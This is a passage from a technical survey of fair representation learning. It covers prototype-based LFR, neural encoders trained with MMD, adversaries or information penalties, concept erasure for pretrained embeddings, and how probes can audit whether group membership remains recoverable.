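The criterion for choosing the constants also makes a large difference. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *iFair*, tested LFR on census data and chose the constants to balance predictive performance and similar treatment of similar people, without regard to parity. The parity gap was 0.26, compared with 0.19 for an ordinary classifier trained on the original data. A producer who uses LFR to achieve parity has to tune it for parity as well.

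### What equal averages guarantee

Suppose there are two prototypes, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The average assignments are (0.6, 0.4) in group 0 and (0.5, 0.5) in group 1. Then L_z = |0.6 − 0.5| + |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.2. The mean prediction in each group depends only on its average assignments:

Group 0: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Group 1: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

The gap between the mean predictions is 0.08. In general, the gap is at most half of L_z multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest scores, which here is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If L_z is zero, the mean predictions are equal whatever the scores are, so a bank could replace w_k with scores for a different label and the means would still be equal.

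Zemel and colleagues point out that this result depends on their "linear classification approach", in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the assignments. The result is also about mean predictions, while banks usually make yes-or-no decisions. The mean prediction equals the acceptance rate only if the bank accepts each applicant with probability ŷ_n, which few banks would do.

### Equal averages can still reveal the group

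Suppose everyone in group 0 earns $50,000, while half of group 1 earns $10,000 and the other half earns $90,000. The prototypes are at $10,000 and $90,000. Everyone in group 0 then gets the assignments (0.5, 0.5), while half of group 1 gets (1, 0) and the other half gets (0, 1), to a very close approximation. The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both groups, so L_z is zero. L_x is also zero, because an equal blend of the two prototypes reconstructs an income of $50,000 exactly.

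Yet a bank that sees the assignments can tell which group every applicant belongs to, since (0.5, 0.5) occurs only in group 0. If it accepts everyone whose second assignment exceeds 0.6, it accepts nobody from group 0 and half of group 1. The parity gap is 0.5, even though L_z is as low as possible. The theorem's guarantee that every classifier is fair requires Z to have the same distribution in each group, but L_z compares only the averages.

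The producer can prevent this by keeping the assignments secret and releasing only one prototype number for each person, drawn at random with the assignments as the probabilities. The probability that a member of group a gets prototype k is then m_k(a). If L_z is zero, the released number is independent of A and the theorem applies to any classifier that uses only that number. If L_z is not zero, no such classifier can have a parity gap above L_z / 2. In the income example, half of each group gets each prototype, so the bank learns nothing about A.

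LFR grew out of a framework that included random assignment. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, such as "White Picket Fences", so that a credit card company could choose which card to show them. They argue that to be fair in their sense, the network would have to sort people at random, with similar probabilities for similar people. Any rule the card company applied to the segments would preserve this fairness.

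Drawing prototypes at random loses information and makes some decisions arbitrary. In the income example, the bank sees a random half of the people earning $50,000 as high earners and the other half as low earners. The draws also reduce accuracy. Suppose applicants with assignments (0.8, 0.2) repay 74 per cent of the time. A bank that sees the assignments can lend to all of them and be right 74 per cent of the time. If it sees only the drawn prototype and lends only to those who get the first, it is right in 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 64 per cent of cases. The producer must also draw only once for each person and store the result, because a bank that could request new draws for the same applicant could average them to work out the assignments.

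It is unclear which version Zemel and colleagues intended. They define Z as a random choice among the prototypes, and their argument that a small L_z leaves little information about A in Z is correct for a drawn prototype. But when they tested the representation on a second task, they used the assignments instead. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, also read the original method as random, but found that the version in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, returns the same continuous values every time. They then recovered A from those values, as "Testing whether group membership can still be recovered" describes. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, documents LFR in version 0.6.1 of AIF360, so anyone who uses that implementation should check what it releases.

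### The 2013 experiments

Zemel and colleagues tested LFR on three datasets:

| Dataset | People | Features | Label | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 20 | Good or bad credit class | Age |
| Adult (US census) | 45,222 | 14 | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | 1,157 | Any days in hospital that year | Age over 65 |

They compared it with three other methods. The first was logistic regression, a standard classifier, with no fairness requirement. The second was Kamiran and Calders' relabelling method, which changes the labels of some people in the training data until both groups have the same share of favourable labels, then trains a naive Bayes classifier. The third, by Kamishima and colleagues, was logistic regression with a penalty for dependence between predictions and A.

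LFR achieved very low discrimination on all three datasets while keeping accuracy fairly high. The relabelling method did well on Adult but much worse on the larger Health data. The penalised regression was more consistent but didn't match LFR overall. Zemel and colleagues found this surprising, because LFR does not directly minimise discrimination in the predictions.

The result is less surprising given that their measure of discrimination is the difference between the two groups' averages of ŷ_n, with no mention of a threshold. If ŷ_n is the model's probability, as it is in L_y, this difference can't exceed half of L_z on the same data. Training LFR to reduce L_z therefore keeps the difference small, but it doesn't limit the parity gap of a bank that accepts everyone above a threshold.

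Zemel and colleagues also checked how much the representation revealed about A. On Adult, the largest difference between men and women in the probability of any one prototype was 0.0027, and the other datasets gave similar results. This is a strong result for a bank that sees only drawn prototypes, because even with 30 prototypes, no classifier could have a parity gap above 30 × 0.0027 / 2, or about 0.04, on Adult. But it guarantees nothing about decisions made with a threshold if the bank sees the assignments.

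In another check, they trained a classifier, or probe, to predict A from the representation. Its accuracy was much closer to the 0.5 of random guessing than that of a similar classifier trained on the original data. However, the probe used a weighted sum of the assignments, just as the predictions do. When L_z is zero, any such sum has the same mean in both groups, so by the paper's measure of accuracy the probe cannot do better than always guessing the larger group. In the income example it would fail completely, while a probe that tested whether assignments were near (0.5, 0.5) would identify everyone's group correctly.

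The transfer test examined whether a representation built for one task could serve another. Zemel and colleagues removed age from the Adult data, trained LFR with income as the label and sex as A, and then trained a linear predictor of age on the assignments. Compared with a linear predictor trained on the original features, its accuracy was less than 7 per cent lower and its discrimination more than 97 per cent lower. The small loss of accuracy is the more informative result, because training did not specifically require the assignments to preserve information about age. The fall in discrimination follows largely from the new predictor also being linear.

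### Consistency and individual fairness

LFR was also meant to provide individual fairness. To test this, Zemel and colleagues introduced a measure called consistency, which compares each person's prediction with those of the k people whose data are most similar. Their printed formula is

1 − (1 / Nk) Σ_n |ŷ_n − Σ_j ŷ_j|

where N is the number of people and j runs over the k nearest neighbours of person n. The formula contains a mistake, because it subtracts the sum of the neighbours' predictions instead of their average. If k is 5 and everyone gets a prediction of 1, each person contributes |1 − 5| = 4 and the consistency is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2, although everyone receives the same treatment. If everyone gets a prediction of 0, it is 1. An older version of the AIF360 documentation repeats the formula, while the current AIF360 documentation uses the average:

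1 − (1 / N) Σ_n |ŷ_n − (1 / k) Σ_j ŷ_j|

Lahoti and colleagues also corrected the mistake, but they compared each person with each neighbour separately and then averaged the differences. The two corrections agree for yes-or-no decisions but can differ for scores between 0 and 1. For example, if half of a person's neighbours score 0.9 and the other half score 0.1, a person who scores 0.5 matches their average but differs from each of them by 0.4. Zhao and Ng (2026) also note in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* that differences can cancel out. They add that a person's result depends on who else is in the comparison group, so it can change even when the prediction doesn't.

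LFR had the highest consistency of the four methods on all three datasets. Zemel and colleagues thought this was probably because L_x rewards the representation for preserving information about X. But they had selected these models for low discrimination, and a model can also achieve both low discrimination and high consistency by giving everyone nearly the same prediction.

Lahoti and colleagues found that LFR can do this. When they tuned it for consistency alone on census data, its consistency was a perfect 1.00. Its AUC was 0.51, which means that a randomly chosen high earner got a higher score than a randomly chosen lower earner only 51 per cent of the time, about as often as with random scores. Its accuracy was still 0.76, because most people in the data earn less than $50,000. When they tuned LFR to balance AUC and consistency, its consistency was 0.92 on the census data and 0.77 on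 German credit, compared with 0.90 and 0.78 for an ordinary classifier trained on the original data.

A uniform rule can also be unfair to everyone. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) imagines a system that advises a university to reject every applicant. The system treats similar people similarly, but applicants who could have succeeded still have a legitimate complaint.

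Even without these problems, consistency would be weak evidence of individual fairness, because it relies on distance in the recorded data instead of a measure of similarity chosen for the task. If the data misrepresent a group, consistency compares that group's members with the wrong people. Because it averages over everyone, it can also hide very unequal treatment of a few. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reports a similar concern from Waller and colleagues, but keeps the measure because it is simple.

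Giving each group its own feature weights weakens the claim further. With prototype scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the two applicants with identical data in the earlier example would get predictions of 0.86 and 0.56. Lahoti and colleagues tested the influence of group membership on 100 artificial people by changing only who belonged to the protected group. LFR's representation changed markedly, while the one from their own method, designed for individual fairness without regard to parity, stayed nearly the same. LFR did better than their method on parity but worse on accuracy and consistency. They concluded that LFR's three aims conflict too much for one representation to satisfy them all.

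### What Zemel and colleagues left open

Zemel and colleagues also had doubts about parity. They noted that every approach to fairness so far tried to remove all differences between groups, even though the outcome a decision-maker wants to predict may really be correlated with group membership. In university admissions, for example, members of one population might be much more likely to succeed than others. LFR could be adapted to enforce a quota, with a different acceptance rate for each group, but they wanted a more general framework that required neither equality nor quotas. So if a producer believes that the base rates really differ, LFR doesn't help them decide how much of the difference to remove.

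They also hoped for richer representations than prototypes. Ren and MacKay call the prototypes "very limiting". In the reconstruction step, LFR can describe a person only as a blend of K fixed examples. This may be adequate for a loan application with 20 entries, but Edwards and Storkey point out that it would be extremely difficult with photographs, because the encoder would have to rebuild each picture by blending a few template images.

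## Neural encoders: distribution matching, adversaries and information penalties

An encoder that is a neural network does not need prototypes. A neural network is a function with many parameters, which a training algorithm changes a little at a time to reduce a loss. It can take photographs or text as input and output any list of numbers as Z. Researchers have built fair encoders with neural networks since 2015, and their methods differ mainly in how they measure the dependence between Z and A during training.

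### The general objective

Edwards and Storkey proposed a loss that most later methods share:

L = α·L_task + β·L_rec + γ·L_fair

L_task is the error of a predictor, a network that predicts Y from Z. L_rec is the error of a decoder, a network that reconstructs X from Z. L_fair measures how strongly Z depends on A. The producer chooses the weights α, β and γ, trains the networks together and then keeps only the encoder. LFR's loss has the same three parts.

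The right weights depend on what the producer knows about later use. If the representation will serve one known task, β can be zero. If the tasks are unknown, L_rec is needed because, as Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) explain in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, the fairness term would otherwise remove everything that doesn't help to predict the training label. For unknown tasks, they got better results with α set to zero. Since only L_task uses Y, people with missing labels can still contribute to the other two terms.

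Most later designs also give A to the decoder. Suppose X includes height and A is sex. A decoder that receives only Z can reconstruct heights well only if Z reveals something about sex. If the decoder also receives A, Z only has to record how tall someone is for their sex, which can be independent of A. Giving A to the decoder therefore reduces the conflict between L_rec and L_fair.

### Distribution matching

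Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, started from the variational autoencoder, a network that adds noise to its representation. For each person, the encoder outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve for every number in Z, and Z is a random draw from these curves. The basic loss is

E[−log p(X | Z, A)] + KL(q(Z | X, A) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is large when the decoder reconstructs X badly. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a person's bell curves q are from a standard curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The standard curve is the same for everybody, so pulling each person's curves towards it makes Z less dependent on A. But the curves still deviate from it, and the average deviation can differ between groups. Louizos and colleagues expected this especially when Y is correlated with A, because a Z that predicts Y then also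 carries information about A.

They therefore added a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the two groups' distributions of Z. As with LFR, equal averages are not enough. Suppose Z is a single number, which is 0 for everyone in group 0, −1 for half of group 1 and +1 for the other half. Both groups average 0. The averages of Z² are 0 and 1, so comparing squares as well would reveal the difference, but other pairs of distributions agree on both. MMD in effect compares the averages of infinitely many such features. It does so by measuring how similar pairs of people are:

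k(z, z′) = exp(−c‖z − z′‖²)

MMD = (average k within group 0) + (average k within group 1) − 2 × (average k between the groups)

The similarity k is 1 for two identical people and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. If the groups have the same distribution, people are on average as similar to members of the other group as to their own, and the terms cancel. With unlimited data, this MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. In the example with c = 1, the average similarity is 1 within group 0, 0.51 within group 1 and 0.37 between them, so the MMD is 1 + 0.51 − 0.74 = 0.77.

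The MMD depends heavily on the constant c. If c is 0.01, everyone in the example looks alike and the MMD falls to 0.0003, although Z still reveals everyone's group. A producer therefore can't conclude from a tiny MMD that the groups overlap. In Madras and colleagues' experiments with US health data, a representation trained with no fairness requirement had an MMD of 0.011, while one trained with a fairness penalty on a classifier's output had an MMD of 0.000034. Yet a probe recovered people's age group from both with the same accuracy, 78.7 per cent, compared with about 74 per cent for always guessing the larger group.

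At each training step, the algorithm takes a small batch of people, computes a weighted sum of the basic loss, the error in predicting Y and the MMD between the groups in the batch, and adjusts all the networks to reduce that sum. To avoid comparing every pair of people in the batch, Louizos and colleagues approximated MMD by comparing the groups' averages on 500 random Fourier features, which are cosines of random weighted sums of Z.

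In their tests on Adult, LFR had the best label accuracy and the lowest discrimination, but a random forest, a powerful non-linear classifier, recovered A from its representation. The variational encoder removed more of the information about A. But Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, later trained a neural probe on a variational fair autoencoder's representation of Adult that predicted A correctly 88.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.5 per cent for always guessing the larger group.

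The method did better where A was irrelevant to the label. Louizos and colleagues used photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, treating the lighting as A and the person's identity as Y. Removing information about lighting raised identification accuracy from 78 to about 85 per cent.

### Adversaries

Edwards and Storkey measured dependence with an adversary, a network that learns to predict A from Z while the encoder is training. If h(Z) is the adversary's estimated probability that A = 1, their fairness loss is

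L_fair = E[A log h(Z) + (1 − A) log(1 − h(Z))]

This is the negative of the adversary's cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, so it rises as the adversary improves. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the encoder, decoder and predictor fixed, and adjust the adversary to raise L_fair.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, and adjust the other networks to lower the whole loss L.

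The encoder and adversary have to stay roughly matched. Edwards and Storkey found that a very accurate adversary gives the encoder only weak signals about how to improve, while an inaccurate one gives it uninformative signals. They sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary's training when its accuracy exceeded about 90 per cent, and pausing the encoder's when the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60 per cent.

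Madras and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy with a loss that relates directly to the parity gap. If the adversary h guesses 0 or 1, their loss is

L_fair(h) = P(h = 0 | A = 0) + P(h = 1 | A = 1) − 1

This is the share of group 0 that the adversary identifies correctly, plus the same share for group 1, minus 1. It is called group-normalised because each group counts equally, whatever its size. An adversary that always predicts the same group scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

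They prove that no classifier using only Z can have a parity gap above the score of the best possible adversary. The proof turns the classifier into an adversary. Suppose a bank accepts a share p₁ of group 1 and a smaller share p₀ of group 0. An adversary that guesses "group 1" for everyone the bank accepts and "group 0" for everyone else scores (1 − p₀) + p₁ − 1 = p₁ − p₀, which is the bank's parity gap. (If the bank favours group 0, the adversary reverses its guesses.) The best adversary scores at least as high as this one, so its score is at least the parity gap.

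The theorem is about the best adversary, while training produces only some adversary. Suppose the trained adversary scores 0.05 but a better one would score 0.30. The producer sees 0.05, yet a bank can reach a parity gap of 0.30. Any adversary's score shows that some classifier has a gap at least that large, but only the best adversary's score shows that none has a larger one. Madras and colleagues' own adversary for Adult had a single hidden layer of eight units, and a bank could easily train something stronger. (They also designed adversaries for equalised odds, which belong with the class-conditional methods in "Enforcing parity on the decision instead of the representation".)

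Their argument against cross-entropy concerns groups of unequal size. Suppose group 1 is 5 per cent of the population and Z is a single bit, equal to 1 for 40 per cent of group 1 and 3 per cent of group 0. Most people with Z = 1 still belong to group 0, so an adversary trained with cross-entropy guesses group 0 for everybody, which corresponds to a score of 0. But a bank that accepts only people with Z = 1 has a parity gap of 0.37, which the group-normalised loss measures. The example slightly overstates the weakness of cross-entropy, because the adversary's estimated probabilities still differ between the two values of Z (about 0.03 and 0.4), and the encoder learns from those probabilities. But it shows that cross-entropy doesn't measure the parity gap.

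In practice, Madras and colleagues had to let the adversary output values between 0 and 1, because training needs an output that varies continuously. They acknowledged that their loss can still be hard to optimise. On the Adult dataset, it gave better accuracy than cross-entropy at small parity gaps. Its advantage was uneven elsewhere, which they attributed to the instability of adversarial training.

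When adversarial training fails, the adversary trained alongside the encoder typically predicts A badly even though A can still be recovered from the representation. Moyer and colleagues found this when they tested Xie and colleagues' method from *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (2017). The original adversary predicted A badly, but a new one trained afterwards on the finished representation was right 88.8 per cent of the time on Adult. Moyer and colleagues couldn't reproduce the low figures that Xie and colleagues had reported, and allowed that they might have built a stronger adversary by accident. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022), which proposes a way to stabilise the training, warns that its encoders have the same weakness.

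Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, argued that defeating every possible classifier is too difficult a training goal. They instead used a network called a critic to estimate the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that one group's representations would have to move to match the other's. If this distance is small, any score that changes only gradually with Z has nearly the same average in both groups. Decisions based on a threshold, like those banks make, can still differ sharply between the groups. For example, if Z is 0.00 for everyone in group 0 and 0.01 for everyone in group 1, the distance is only 0.01, but a threshold at 0.005 separates the groups perfectly. They also used a linear critic, which can compare only the groups' averages and so would miss the difference in the earlier example with values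 of −1, 0 and +1.

### Information penalties

The mutual information I(Z; A) is the average reduction in uncertainty about A from learning Z. It equals H(A) − H(A | Z), where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. It is zero only if Z and A are independent.

This equation explains why a weak adversary is misleading. The adversary's cross-entropy is never below H(A | Z), so subtracting it from H(A) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Training the encoder against the adversary lowers this bound, but the mutual information itself can stay high. *FairEnc* (2026), which trains fair image and text encoders to detect glaucoma, makes the same objection to other lower-bound estimators.

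Moyer and colleagues derived an upper limit that needs no adversary:

I(Z; A) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | A)

≤ I(Z; X) + E[−log p(X | Z, A)] − H(X | A)

The first line holds if the encoder receives only X, because Z then can't reveal anything about A that X doesn't. The second holds because a decoder's average error, measured this way, is at least the uncertainty about X that remains given Z and A. H(X | A) depends only on the data, so it doesn't affect training. The remaining terms are a penalty on how much information Z contains about X and the error of a decoder that receives A. Z has limited room, and using it to store information about A is wasteful because the decoder already has A.

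Training is then a single minimisation. To estimate I(Z; X), Moyer and colleagues compared the bell curves of every pair of people in a batch, which is fast because the divergence between two bell curves has a simple formula. On Adult, a probe trained afterwards predicted A with 77.6 per cent accuracy, well below the figures for the variational and adversarial encoders but still ten points above always guessing the larger group. The representation was therefore far from independent of A. Its label accuracy of 84.2 per cent matched the variational encoder's.

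The upper limit also gives a producer no usable guarantee, because H(X | A) is unknown for real data with many features. Even if the amount of information about A were known exactly, a small amount could accompany a large parity gap. For example, if a bank accepts 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another of equal size, its decisions carry only 0.03 bits of information about A, although the parity gap is 0.20.

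Gitiaux and Rangwala (2021), in *Fair Representations by Compression*, took the idea further and left out any direct penalty on dependence between Z and A. They rely on an exact version of the same relation:

I(Z; A) = I(Z; X) + H(X | Z, A) − H(X | A)

If adding one bit to Z removes 0.7 bits of uncertainty about X for a decoder that already has A, the other 0.3 bits add to the information about A in Z. Compression removes such wasteful bits first. The encoder outputs a string of zeros and ones, and an extra network predicts each bit from those before it. The more predictable the string, the less information it contains. The encoder and the extra network both minimize the same loss, E[−log p(X | Z, A)] + β·H(Z), where β now sets the strength of the compression. In tests on images, census, criminal justice and health data, the method matched or beat its rivals overall. An adversarial encoder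 failed on the images, possibly because training got stuck with an adversary that had no predictive power.

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2022) proved in *SoFaiR* that, under the best possible trade-off between code length and reconstruction error, Z contains no information about A up to a certain code length and increasing amounts beyond it. That length may be too short for a bank's intended tasks.

Exact independence is easier to achieve in theory. Zamani, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Skoglund (2024), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness*, showed that a representation independent of A can hold at most H(Y | A) bits of information about the label, and constructed encoders that sometimes reach this limit. The constructions assume discrete data with a known joint distribution, and the encoders can use A and Y as well as X. A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*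 (2025), permits a small violation of parity.

### Choosing a method

For tables of data with two groups, MMD is a reasonable first choice because it is easy to add to any encoder and doesn't require training an adversary. Compression is about as easy to train and did better in Gitiaux and Rangwala's tests on images. An adversary takes more work, but it can detect differences that MMD misses when c is badly chosen, and the group-normalised version targets the parity gap directly.

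The number of pairs of distributions to match grows quickly with the number of groups, and ten groups form 45 pairs. Xie and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer an adversary that chooses among all the groups. Louizos and colleagues had already avoided the problem by comparing each group with the whole population, which takes only ten comparisons for ten groups. Small groups are a harder problem for MMD, because a group that makes up 2 per cent of the data has about two members in a batch of 100. Compression never compares groups during training, and Gitiaux and Rangwala used it with up to 18 combinations of sex and age. If A is continuous, such as exact age, an adversary can predict its value directly, as in *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018).

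All of these methods need A during training, but they need it for each new applicant only if the encoder takes A as an input. Louizos and colleagues' encoder does, as does LFR, while Moyer and colleagues' takes only X. Madras and colleagues allow either. An encoder that receives A can adjust each group separately, which may preserve more information, but the producer then has to collect A from every applicant. Moyer and colleagues warn that this may be expensive or legally inadvisable.

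### Setting the fairness weight

No formula gives the right γ. The usual approach is to train encoders with a range of weights, freeze each one, train an ordinary classifier on its output and measure accuracy and the parity gap on people whom neither has seen. Madras and colleagues varied γ from 0.1 to 4 and took the median result of seven classifiers for each encoder. Invented results for a lender might look like this:

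| γ | Accuracy | Parity gap | Accuracy − gap | Accuracy − 3 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The producer can discard γ = 2, because γ = 1 is better on both measures. The remaining four points form the curve. Moving from γ = 0 to γ = 1 reduces the gap by 12 points and accuracy by 3. Moving from γ = 1 to γ = 4 reduces the gap by another 4 points and accuracy by another 5.

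Edwards and Storkey chose the model with the highest accuracy − t × gap, where t is how many points of accuracy the producer would give up to reduce the gap by one point. With t = 1 the choice is γ = 1, and with t = 3 it is γ = 4. A regulator who caps the gap at 0.05 also leaves only γ = 4. The curve can't settle this choice, which depends on the reasons for requiring parity. When base rates differ, a gap of zero also forces some errors, as *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) notes. ("What parity costs when base rates differ" covers how many, and an experiment on Adult in which the adversary's weight grows.)

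Small differences on the curve may be noise. With 600 test applicants in one group and 400 in the other, and acceptance rates near 40 per cent, the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.03, which is too large to distinguish a gap of 0.06 from one of 0.07. The curve also describes only one classifier on one task. If the later tasks are unknown, the producer should plot the accuracy of a strong probe for A instead of the parity gap, as Gitiaux and Rangwala did.

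Tracing the curve can take a long time, because each weight requires training a new encoder. *SoFaiR* avoids this by training one encoder whose bits the producer can hide or reveal afterward. Producing 16 points on an image dataset took about 8 hours, compared with 137 when training a separate encoder for each. *SoFaiR* also shows which information is lost as the parity requirement tightens. On Adult with sex as A, information about working hours degraded first, then relationship status and occupation, and finally marital status.

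### Encoders for pretrained models

The early experiments used small networks and mostly small datasets, so their rankings are mainly of historical interest. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 starts from a large model that others have trained on text or images. Such a model turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that can serve many tasks. Removing A from embeddings is called concept erasure, and it usually leaves the large model unchanged.

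The simplest erasure methods are linear. They find and remove the directions in the embedding that reveal A. One of them, LEACE, uses a formula that guarantees no linear classifier can predict A afterwards, though non-linear classifiers often still can. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), Akbari and colleagues report that earlier non-linear methods were also vulnerable to such classifiers. Their method uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a relative of MMD that measures dependence between Z and any kind of A, including a continuous one. They use the method to track how much useful information is lost as erasure proceeds.

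Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, got better results with a method close to that of 2015. Their encoder compresses a language model's embedding, a decoder reconstructs the embedding from Z and A, and the loss adds an HSIC penalty to the reconstruction error. When the task was to predict people's professions from their biographies, with gender as A, their encoder kept more information about profession than Obliviator did for a given amount of leakage, even though only Obliviator could use the profession labels in training.

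Simai and colleagues also prove that if reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of A, no other encoder whose output is independent of A can preserve more information about X. The proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of A. This is doubtful for biographies, since profession and gender are correlated. They acknowledge that when the assumption fails, an encoder can't both keep everything useful and erase A. The theorem also doesn't show that training achieves either perfect reconstruction or independence.

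*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a block that fits inside almost any neural network. The block converts the network's internal representation into random Fourier features, computes each group's average and removes the directions in which the averages differ. The producer needs A to find these directions but not to encode new people. The block was tested on text, tables and images, including with several attributes at once and their intersections. The proof that every later classifier's output is independent of A assumes that A affects the features in a particular, affine way. Without that assumption, the simplest version guarantees only that weighted sums of the features have equal averages across groups, much like LFR. More elaborate versions also compare the groups' covariances and higher moments.

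Erasing A can damage other information that a later task needs, and the producer often doesn't know what that information is. *MANCE* (2026) tries to limit the damage by keeping altered representations within the region that real ones occupy.

Similar methods exist for vision-language models such as CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption. FairerCLIP applies an HSIC penalty to both image and text embeddings, according to *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026). FairCLIP instead continues training the model with a weighted fairness penalty added to its usual loss, and *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) extends this to several attributes. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) computes the altered embeddings directly and handles intersections such as gender and skin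 tone. *SegDebias* (2025) describes some methods that make the adjustment only at inference time.

Pretraining is now used for tabular data as well. The model in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) produces fair representations for a new dataset without training a new encoder, and its results were competitive with LFR's. But it is designed for class-conditional alignment, so a producer who needs demographic parity can't rely on it. Older designs remain in use. For example, the method in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) includes a variational autoencoder with an MMD penalty. Other recent encoders, such as the one in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), come with certificates, which are covered in "Testing whether group membership can still be recovered".

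## Testing whether group membership can still be recovered

Even when an encoder's adversary fails to predict A from the representation Z, or the MMD is close to zero, another model may still be able to recover A. The producer should therefore train new probes to predict A from Z before releasing it. The producer can go further and compute a certificate, which is a proven upper limit on the parity gap of any classifier that uses Z and holds with a stated probability.

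### How to run an audit

An audit with probes has four steps:

1. Freeze the encoder and encode people whose data played no part in training it. Split them into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. On the training set, fit several kinds of probe, such as logistic regression, a random forest, boosted trees and neural networks larger than any adversary the encoder trained against. Give the probes exactly what the data consumer will receive.
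3. Use the validation set to choose the best probe and its settings.
4. Measure that probe once on the test set and report the result with a confidence interval.

The audit has to use people the system was not trained on. *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (Vassøy, Kille and Langseth, 2026) gives two reasons why some published recommender systems seem to hide A perfectly. Either the researchers tested the system on its training users, whose group membership it could filter out one by one, or their probe overfitted and guessed at random for users it had not seen.

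Plain accuracy is a poor measure when the groups differ in size, because a probe that always guesses the larger group is usually right. Balanced accuracy averages the probe's accuracy within each group, so this probe would score 0.5. The AUC (or AUROC) for telling members of group 1 from members of group 0 is also 0.5 for a useless probe, and it doesn't depend on a threshold.

### From balanced accuracy to the parity gap

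Madras and colleagues' group-normalised score for an adversary is the same thing as twice its balanced accuracy, minus 1. Their theorem, that no classifier using only Z can have a parity gap above the best possible adversary's score, therefore applies directly to probes. If the best possible probe has a balanced accuracy of b, then

parity gap ≤ 2b − 1

If b is 0.55, no classifier that uses Z can have a gap above 0.10. If b is 0.75, the limit is 0.50.

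Suppose an encoder sorts the 1,000 loan applicants of the running example into three categories:

| Value of Z | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 (40%) | 120 (30%) |
| 2 | 210 (35%) | 140 (35%) |
| 3 | 150 (25%) | 140 (35%) |

For each value, the best probe guesses the group in which that value is more common. It guesses group 0 for value 1 and group 1 for value 3, and either guess is equally good for value 2. If it guesses group 0 for value 2, it correctly identifies 75 per cent of group 0 and 35 per cent of group 1, so b is 0.55 and the limit, 2b − 1, is 0.10. A bank that accepts only people with value 1 has a gap of exactly 0.10, so the limit can't be lowered. The best probe's AUC is never lower than b, so 2 × AUC − 1 is also a valid limit, but it is looser, at about 0.14 in this example.

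Sampling error matters as much here as it does for a measured parity gap. If the test set has 600 people from one group and 400 from the other, and b is near 0.5, a measured value of 0.10 for 2b − 1 is compatible with true values from 0.04 to 0.16. Reducing the margin of error to ±0.02 takes about 5,000 test people in each group.

### Why a failed probe proves little

A probe trained after the encoder is finished may fail to recover group membership only because the probe is too weak. The same is true of an adversary trained alongside the encoder.

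In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) tested whether probes could recover group membership from the output of adversarially trained encoders on Adult. Against MaxEnt-ARL, probes of the kind used in its training were 50.00 per cent accurate, no better than random guessing, but a probe reached 85.18 per cent after a simple preprocessing step. Against Madras and colleagues' encoder, a probe as small as the original adversary was 72.05 per cent accurate, and one with three layers of 200 units was 84.58 per cent accurate.

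Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, compared the gap that an auditor reported at the end of training with the gap of a classifier trained later to predict A. One dataset consisted of points on two rolled-up surfaces, the other of images of simple shapes:

| Data | Encoder's training | Auditor's gap | Later classifier's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls | Cross-entropy adversary | 0.05 | 0.79 |
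| Rolls | Group-normalised adversary | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Rolls | Noise added to Z | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Shapes | Cross-entropy adversary | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Shapes | Group-normalised adversary | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Shapes | Noise added to Z | 0.14 | 0.20 |

A producer who relied on the adversary would have released a representation of the rolls with a reported gap of 0.04 and an actual gap of at least 0.80.

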